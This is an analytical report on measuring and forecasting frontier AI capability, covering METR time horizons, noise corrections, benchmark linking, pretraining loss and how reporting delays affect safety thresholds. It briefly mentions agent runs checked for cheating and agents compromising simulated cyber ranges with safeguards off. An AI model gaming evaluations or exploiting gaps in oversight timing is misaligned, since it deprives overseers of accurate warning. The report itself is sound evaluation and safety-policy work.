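Three Anthropic models have each held METR's record for the longest time horizon: Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These horizons form a short series of real data for trying the reverse filter. The table shows them as base-2 logarithms, so a rise of 1 is a doubling, along with the results of applying the filter with an α of 0.6. That value is an assumption, close to the lowest weight economists found for individual valuers.

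| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published horizon | 4.9 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |
| Base-2 logarithm of hours | 2.29 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Rise in doublings | | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| Horizon after the reverse filter | | 21.8 hours | 19.4 hours |

The filter raises Opus 4.6 to 21.8 hours but puts Mythos Preview 11% lower, although AISI saw some of its largest gains in cyber capability with Mythos Preview. This happens because, with α = 0.6, the filter subtracts 40% of the previous rise from each new one. Here it subtracts 0.52 doublings, which is more than the 0.42 doublings by which METR's reading rose from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That rise was small because the suite had almost no tasks hard enough to measure a larger one. Any reading below 17.2 hours would have produced a fall. If METR had had enough long tasks and measured 30 hours, the same filter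 would have given 55 hours.

A different α doesn't help much. With 0.4, the implied fall is 46%, and it disappears only if α is above 0.68.

The filter suits an index in which valuers return to the same buildings at regular intervals. Each METR reading is for a different model, and METR fits each model's success curve separately, so the estimate for Mythos Preview carried over nothing from the Opus 4.6 result for the filter to remove. The readings also come at irregular intervals. These three models came out two to two and a half months apart, but METR's new suite came six months after its estimate for Mythos Preview. If valuers carried over 40% of a change after two months, they would carry over only about 6% after six, so the filter would need a different α for each gap even if the valuers' behaviour stayed the same.

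METR also revises its published figures for existing models. In January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quoted 290 minutes for Opus 4.5. The revised suite raised that to 320 minutes. METR then found that a penalty term in its calculation was flattening the fitted curves, and removing it in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is now about 293 minutes. An analyst who mixed figures from before and after the correction would mistake a change in METR's calculation for a change in the models.

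Capability analysts also have few independent series to check a correction against. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of the public record and found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, so those 52 share tasks and methods and may share errors. Other series disagree. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in all but the measure built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. Anyone who chose α to match WeirdML would get a different answer from someone who matched the other three.

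### Testing old models again

Testers can estimate the elicitation gap, g, more directly. An old model's true capability doesn't change, so if a new scaffold raises its score by five points, its gap has shrunk by five points, apart from noise. Testers could keep a panel of old models and rerun them all whenever they change their scaffold, prompts or token budget, which would let them compare old and new models under the same conditions.

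The CORE-Bench results show why the panel must include the newest models as well. When testers moved from the benchmark team's scaffold to Claude Code, Opus 4.1's score fell by almost ten points and Opus 4.5's rose by 36. A correction estimated from Opus 4.1 would have had the wrong sign for Opus 4.5. Someone who had tried Claude Code only on Opus 4.1 would have concluded that it elicited less capability, and might never have used it on Opus 4.5.

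AISI's cyber tests are closer to a working panel, because AISI ran the past year's models at two token limits and found a trend about 60% steeper at the higher one. If the trend is in doublings, each doubling at the lower limit widens the gap between the two results by 0.6 doublings. An analyst who has only the next model's results at the lower limit could use that slope to estimate its results at the higher one. Adding a fixed amount to every model's result would underestimate the newest models.

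That estimate is still a forecast of g, and one badly matched scaffold can ruin it. Running the new model with several scaffolds and budgets costs more but doesn't rely on the past pattern continuing. It's also worth keeping the original scores next to the revised ones, with the date each elicitation method became available.

### Readings at the ceiling

METR effectively published a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview's horizon. Statisticians call such a reading censored, and their standard method treats it as evidence against horizons below 16 hours. Unlike an ordinary reading of 16 hours, it doesn't favour a horizon of 20 hours over one of 60.

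Suppose an analyst extrapolates from Opus 4.6 before the test, using METR's doubling time of 131 days, and expects a horizon of about 16 hours, with a typical error of one doubling either way. If the analyst treats METR's result as an ordinary reading, the best estimate stays at 16 hours. If the analyst treats it as a lower bound, the median estimate rises to about 25 hours, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 50. This estimate is more sensible than the reverse filter's 19.4 hours, and treating the result as a lower bound can never make the test's ceiling look like a decline in capability.

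But the part of that answer above 16 hours comes entirely from the analyst's expectations. An analyst who thought large jumps were common would get a much longer upper tail from the same test result. A lower-bound model allows for a jump when the test is saturated, but only harder tasks can show whether one happened.

### Weighing a reading by its noise

A state-space filter treats true capability as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and each test result as that quantity plus an error. It first predicts the next value and then moves part of the way towards the new reading. The share it moves is

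weight = (prediction error)² ÷ [(prediction error)² + (reading error)²]

A new reading can be combined with a prediction from the earlier trend, with more weight given to whichever has the smaller typical error. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a typical measurement error of about 0.93 doublings. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 predicts 7.3 hours. If we assume that this prediction has a typical error of 0.78 doublings, the new reading gets a weight of 0.41, and the combined estimate is 9 hours instead of the measured 12.

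So the filter recreates appraisal smoothing, with nearly the same α as the cautious valuer in the earlier examples. It will usually be more accurate than the raw readings if capability grows steadily, but it will lag when capability jumps. An analyst can reduce the problem by building the possibility of jumps into the filter. Suppose one new model in 20 is a jump, which typically moves the horizon two further doublings away from the prediction. A reading eight times the prediction would raise the probability of a jump from 5% to only 20% if the test were as noisy as METR's was for Opus 4.6. With a typical reading error of 0.3 doublings, the same result would raise the probability to 83%, so better tests help more than a better filter does.

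### Removing noise by adding more

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tried correcting for noise in human completion times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In a noisy list, the longest times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so a model that solves those tasks appears able to handle longer work than it can. This mostly affects models near the top of the suite.

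Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the time horizon each time, and measured how fast the horizon rose as the noise increased. He then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that adding as much noise as the data already contained would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.57. Removing the existing noise should shorten it by the same factor, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

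The extrapolation is fragile because Barry inferred the effect of removing existing noise from the effect of adding more. In individual simulations, the effect of adding an equal amount of noise ranged from no change to a 150% longer horizon. He judges that the correction could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed, so the correction would lower recent growth as well as the latest estimates. If the figure for Opus 4.5 stayed at 4.9 hours, the next step would shrink from 1.29 doublings to about 0.64.

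The table puts the published horizon for Opus 4.6 next to the results of several other calculations.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Reverse filter, α = 0.6 | 21 h 48 min |
| METR's published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| State-space filter, with the assumptions above | about 9 h |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| SIMEX, tasks that are not public | 5 h 20 min |

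All six are inside METR's interval. The filter borrowed from property is the only one that raises the estimate. Removing the public tasks lowers it a lot, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. A drop like this might suggest that answers had leaked into training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Barry thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

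SIMEX reduced the effect of some of those choices. Four different shapes for the success curve gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The version that gave every model the same slope hardly needed correcting and best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

### Joining old and new versions of a test

When evaluators replace a saturated suite, they need to know how a gain on the old version translates to the new one. Costa took seven models that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two results. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Costa found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. By that estimate, if the 1.29 doublings between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had been measured on the old suite, they would equal 1.56 doublings on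 the new one, a 2.9-fold rise instead of a 2.4-fold one.

Seven models are too few to settle the matter. Costa calculates that a link of this size would reliably detect a change of scale only if it were about 25% or larger. To detect a 10% change, METR would need about 31 shared models, and a similar link between two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, would need about 23. These numbers assume that future links would have the same noise and spread of models. Choosing models from across the old range, including weak ones, could reduce the number needed. Costa's simple regression also treats the old horizons as exact, so errors in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low.

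The slope of the MMLU link depends on the scale the analyst uses. On a logistic scale it is 0.98, which looks like a simple shift in difficulty, but on raw percentages it is 1.31, which suggests that the new test also spreads scores further apart than the old one.

Ranking models correctly is much easier than measuring the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI services have become cheaper at constant quality. Ten older benchmarks linked the generations of tests, and six of them showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but under two of Zhu's three treatments of measurement error it cut the contribution of rising capability to about half. Because a jump is a distance between models, an index can rank every model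 correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of a jump's size.

### Quick estimates and trends

METR's evaluations take time, so forecasters sometimes try to predict the results from benchmark scores that companies publish on release day. They combine the scores into one capability number, fit a line relating that number to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for earlier models, and use it to estimate the new model's horizon. In February 2026, one forecaster did this for Opus 4.6 with ten benchmarks and a line fitted to eight models. The first estimate was far above what most people expected, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

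The forecaster suspected that companies publish their most flattering scores, so, like a cautious valuer, they discounted the surprising evidence and settled on 8.7 hours. Followers on social media had guessed 7.9. METR's figure, after its March correction, was 12 hours, about half a doubling above both guesses. If Barry's 7 hours 38 minutes is closer to the truth, the cautious guesses were more accurate than METR's figure. When Google published a full set of scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro soon afterwards, the method's estimates changed, with ARC-AGI-2 rated easier than before and GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Estimates that one new set of scores can reorder are useful for deciding what to test first, but they aren't precise enough to measure a step between two models.

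Extrapolations of METR's own trend have also been too low. The long-run trend implied that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be slightly less than 20 hours. In January, Cotra forecast about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40, to allow for the possibility that recent growth was faster. By November, models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

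A forecast based on a shorter history would have been more accurate. METR noted in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to between three and five in 2024, but it had only six data points. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the January revision confirmed the faster pace, with the time horizons of recent models doubling about every three and a half months. Starting from 4.9 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months predicts 16 hours a year later, METR's 131 days predicts 34, and three and a half months predicts 53. The reported working week, about 40 hours, is between the last two. Anyone who waited until the change of pace was statistically secure would have used the seven-month forecast, the least accurate of the three, though the comparison is rough because the suite changed.

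### Forecasts at two levels of elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) accounted for the elicitation gap by making two forecasts. For each, they predicted the best Chatbot Arena rating from the date, then used an S-curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. For the low-elicitation forecast, they tested 17 models with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

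Backtests on older question-and-answer benchmarks looked reasonable. Predictions for the best models had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when the researchers predicted scores from the date alone. But some of these tests covered only about two months, while the published forecasts covered a year or more.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high forecast was about six points above the best score shortly before its date. The low forecast was much further off, since a deliberately minimal scaffold has reached about 74%. They predicted a 33-point gap between careful and simple testing, but the actual gap was around seven points. They used a different scaffold from the minimal one, but that seems unlikely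 to explain a 20-point error when both are so basic.

The researchers had warned of the likely reason, which is that nearly all their data came from models that improved through better pretraining, before companies trained models to reason at length. Newer models do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. Adding the old gap of about 30 points to a simple-scaffold score of 74% would have given a forecast above 100%. The two forecasts were still useful as a range, because the best score fell between them.

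The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, was probably too slow. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Opus 4.6, released in February, passed four of the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite on 86% to 100% of attempts, though METR's pass mark differs from the score Pimpale and colleagues forecast. A forecast of a benchmark score also doesn't show how useful a model will be in practice. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

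### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss could give an early signal, as share prices do in property, because a company can measure it before a model has learned to use tools or follow instructions. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

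Loss doesn't depend on scaffolds or human graders, and it is far from the kind of ceiling that benchmarks reach. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a shared measure of progress and published OpenAI's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Since loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

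In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. This omission is serious because OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). If those scores are on the ECI's scale, as they appear to be, the difference is nearly three times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

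Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, although GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models behind the large cyber gains that AISI saw in April, but anyone using loss alone would have expected those gains from GPT-4.5.

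OpenAI's models allow two rough tests of whether changes in loss come before changes in capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that growth in OpenAI's best ECI scores about doubled in mid-to-late 2024. (Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor about a year later.) OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024, so it gave no warning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but neither the ECI nor MCI, a capability measure that Kinniment and colleagues estimate alongside time horizons, did the same. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about why this happened.

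METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while benchmark scores increasingly depend on long chains of reasoning. A model could become much better at each prediction without improving as much at using thousands of them. The capability gains from better pretraining may also not have fully appeared yet, in which case loss would turn out to have been an early warning.

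A simpler account is that the loss record contains a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within about six months, starting with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming together. The record would then resemble the valuation of a building that nobody reappraised for two years. Spread evenly over the roughly four years of data, the total fall in loss is about 0.05 a year, which is twice the early rate and a third of the recent one. gw treats the delay as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

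Measurement problems could also have distorted the record. The set of unseen text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their tokens and training data differ. Even within one company, nobody can reliably convert a loss into particular skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

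For people outside the companies, loss hasn't been an early indicator. OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November, about nine months after the break in the trend. By then, outsiders had tested several of the models. If a company reported each new base model's loss on a fixed set of text when pretraining finished, and later reported its benchmark results, outsiders would get an earlier warning and could check how often such warnings were right.

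## How long a jump can go unnoticed, and what that means for safety thresholds

A company's own staff usually start using a new model before anyone outside can test it. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and the model's release as separate events. METR tested an early version of the model in March 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. METR published its estimate of at least 16 hours on 8 May, between five and ten weeks after the test.

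Testing accounts for only part of such a delay. METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of tasks, then launches about 1,000 runs. The runs should take a day, but the software often breaks and METR has to restart some. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. It publishes a result only after the model is public, so when it tests a model before release, the developer's schedule adds to the wait.

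The delay varies a lot even for models that are already public. After a model's release, METR took 15 days to publish its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and about eleven weeks for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the Mythos Preview result appeared, METR still had no estimate for GPT-5.5, the other model behind the large cyber gains that AISI saw in April. Academic studies usually take much longer.

If time horizons double every T months and a published result is d months old, the best current horizon is about 2^(d/T) times the published one. The table shows this factor for METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, its 131-day doubling time for models since 2023, and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

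| Age of result | Doubling every 7 months | Every 131 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Two months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Four months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| A year | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |

A two-month delay used to be a small problem, but it now hides about half a doubling. Small errors in the doubling time don't change these factors much. Doubling times changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, and an error of that size would move the six-month factor in the last column from 3.2 to between 2.9 and 3.6. It is less certain how much capability a factor of 3.2 represents, because Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty.

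The table assumes steady growth, and a jump adds to that. If a new model has four times the horizon that the trend predicts, a two-month-old result from before the jump understates the new model's horizon by a factor of about six. If tests are six months apart and results take two months to report, a jump just after a test can stay hidden for eight months. A jump at a random time stays hidden for five months on average.

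### How soon an acceleration shows

Detecting an acceleration takes several measurements, unlike a jump, which is visible in a single good one. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how soon their combined benchmark index would reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a known date and faster afterwards, and generated benchmark scores for them. They then estimated capability from the scores and fitted two joined lines to the best models' results, estimating where the lines met as part of the fit. They counted the acceleration as detected if the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one.

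With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect. Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Raising it from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Letting the fit choose the break date probably contributes, because a search over many dates will often find one after which the random errors happen to point upwards.

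Suppose progress has accelerated in 100 of 1,000 such records, and the method catches every case. It would also raise about 342 false alarms in the other 900, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using an alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

On real data, the method places a break in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set, so their rule would not have raised an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught the change but also raised more false alarms.

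People took far longer than two or three months to recognise the change. METR raised the possibility in March 2025, eleven months after the estimated break. Ho and colleagues published their estimate of the break in late 2025. In April 2026, two years after the break, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because the simulations assume that someone already has a suitable index and is looking for a break, but Ho and colleagues' index did not exist in 2024. The break may also have come later than April. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and if that was the break, METR noticed a possible change six months later.

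To avoid mistaking a good fit to past data for a real change, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. For the three accelerating measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so 2024 brought both a jump and an acceleration.

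Epoch AI also checked that companies' more frequent releases weren't just making progress look faster. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

### Forecasts that start from an old trend

A trend line fitted to a long record counts old models as heavily as new ones, so it adjusts slowly after the pace changes. In METR's January 2026 data, time horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). A forecaster would therefore expect time horizons to grow 3.6-fold in a year using the longer period, or 17-fold using the shorter one.

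Cotra had to choose between these trends in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, only a little above the long-run trend, and she gave a 60% chance to a horizon between 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In early March Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure them.

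Her new forecast depended on both a higher starting point and a faster pace. The table shows the end-of-December projections under different assumptions about Opus 4.6, which was released in early February.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 35 hours | 96 hours |
| 7.6 hours (after Barry's correction for noise) | 22 hours | 61 hours |

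If the 12-hour figure was right, even the slow trend would take horizons well past Cotra's January median. If Barry's correction was right and the slow trend continued, her January forecast would have been almost exactly right. She had good reason to revise her forecast, but the measurement's confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to determine by how much.

She also had evidence from outside the test suite. Agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, and had done so better than most people expected. The level reported in November, tasks that take people about a working week, was near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. That result doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the year had not ended and the test suite had changed.

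### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

METR has since looked for an acceleration inside one company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff reviewed Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

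The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates under other reasonable assumptions range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster.

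When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that other companies' models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks. A real acceleration at one company would also look weaker in an index that includes competitors whose pace hasn't changed.

It is hard to tell from public models alone whether Anthropic's progress accelerated or jumped once. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. After four months, it will have risen 10 points whether it made a single extra jump of 5 points or its pace doubled permanently. After a year, it will have risen 20 points with the jump and 30 with the faster pace. Someone who measures a new model in the first few months therefore needs later models to tell which happened.

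The estimated size of an acceleration can also be misleading just after a jump. When Anthropic placed the start of the acceleration at the release of Opus 4.5, its index appeared to grow 1.86 times as fast afterwards. Moving the start to Opus 4.6 raised that factor to 4.28, because the sharp rise to Mythos Preview made up most of the short period that followed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that the data also fit a substantial jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore mistake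 an acceleration for a one-off jump and recognize it late.

They also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the main finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

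Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, did score above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Both reports could be right. The companies may be at different stages, and their indices may respond differently to the same improvement. A single model above the trend could also be either the start of an acceleration or a one-off gain. Outsiders faced the same uncertainty about Anthropic in April, after Mythos Preview.

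### When a company crosses its own threshold

Safety policies can depend on these estimates. Anthropic's policy, as revised in July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

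In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa reports that the private version called an overall speedup factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 around the later benchmark estimate, nobody could confidently say whether Anthropic's speedup was above or below 2.

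Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At the reported pace, the best time horizons would have doubled in that time.

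By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Under the wording "observe or expect", Anthropic should be able to act before the measurements are conclusive, but it also decides how strong its expectation must be.

An earlier case shows why the quality of evidence matters even when the conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted a missing response as a negative one. What reassured METR was partly evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, such as METR's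 own test results. METR published the review in May, about three months after the release, when Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview.

### Test frequency, elicitation and safety margins

Companies' safety frameworks differ in what prompts a new test. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 linked tests mainly to new deployments and combined automated tests with deeper studies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 used alert thresholds meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

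Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies should update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They should also run lighter tests in between, at points they define by time, training compute or other changes.

The frameworks are more alike on elicitation. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's calls for scaffolding like that of the systems people will probably build with the model. The EU code requires testers to draw out as much capability as realistic misusers could. It also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment, but doesn't specify its size.

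The delay formula gives a rough alert level. Suppose a rule must prevent a model from reaching a critical time horizon of 40 hours unnoticed, horizons double every 3.6 months, and a result takes two months to reach the people who act on it. With a test every three months, horizons can grow for five months before those people see the next result. That growth is a factor of 2.6, so the alert level should be 40 ÷ 2.6, or about 15 hours. The last column shows the alert level if the test shows only a sixth of the true horizon, as happened with the lower token limit in AISI's comparison of 40-minute and four-hour cyber tasks.

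| Time between tests | Growth before the next result | Alert level, good elicitation | Alert level, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 3 months | 2.6 times | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 4.7 times | 8.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 12 months | 15 times | 2.7 hours | 27 minutes |

These alert levels allow for growth on the trend but not for a jump. To allow for a fourfold jump as well, the level for tests run every three months with good elicitation would have to fall to just under four hours. METR had already measured a longer horizon than that for Opus 4.5 in 2025.

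A very low alert level soon stops being useful, because every new model exceeds it and the people who receive the alerts learn to ignore them. More frequent tests and larger token budgets reduce the margin needed, which allows a higher alert level. With tests every three months, moving from weak to good elicitation raises the alert level sixfold, while switching to monthly tests raises it by less than half.

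### A threshold crossed in eight months

Results on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an AI agent to attack, show how quickly models can cross a threshold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small network with weak defences. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never compromised AISI's hardest range, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

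The result may overstate how the agents would do against a real company, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the agents extra access at the start. AISI still says it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

A rule that required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded in, say, 20% of attempts on the hardest range would have given no advance warning here. The earlier model scored zero, and the next models AISI reported on succeeded every time. This can happen even if capability grows steadily, because a range is a single task. On METR's tasks, models often succeed on every attempt at a given task or fail on every attempt, so a modest improvement can raise the success rate on one task from near zero to near 100%.

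The average success rate over many tasks changes more slowly. At the typical slope of METR's curves, the time horizon has to double about seven times for the expected success rate at a given task length to rise from 10% to 90%. That would take more than two years at the current pace. Using several ranges of closely spaced difficulty, or counting the attack steps each model completes, would therefore give earlier warning than using one very hard range.

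### Missed jumps and false alarms

If a company misses a dangerous jump, it may release a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. It can later restrict access through its own website, but if it has published the weights, it can't get them back. A false alarm can delay a useful product, take up researchers' time, and make people less willing to act on the next alarm, which may be real.

If missing a dangerous jump is r times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a jump is above 1/(1 + r). This threshold is about 5% if a miss is 20 times as bad, and 25% if it is three times as bad.

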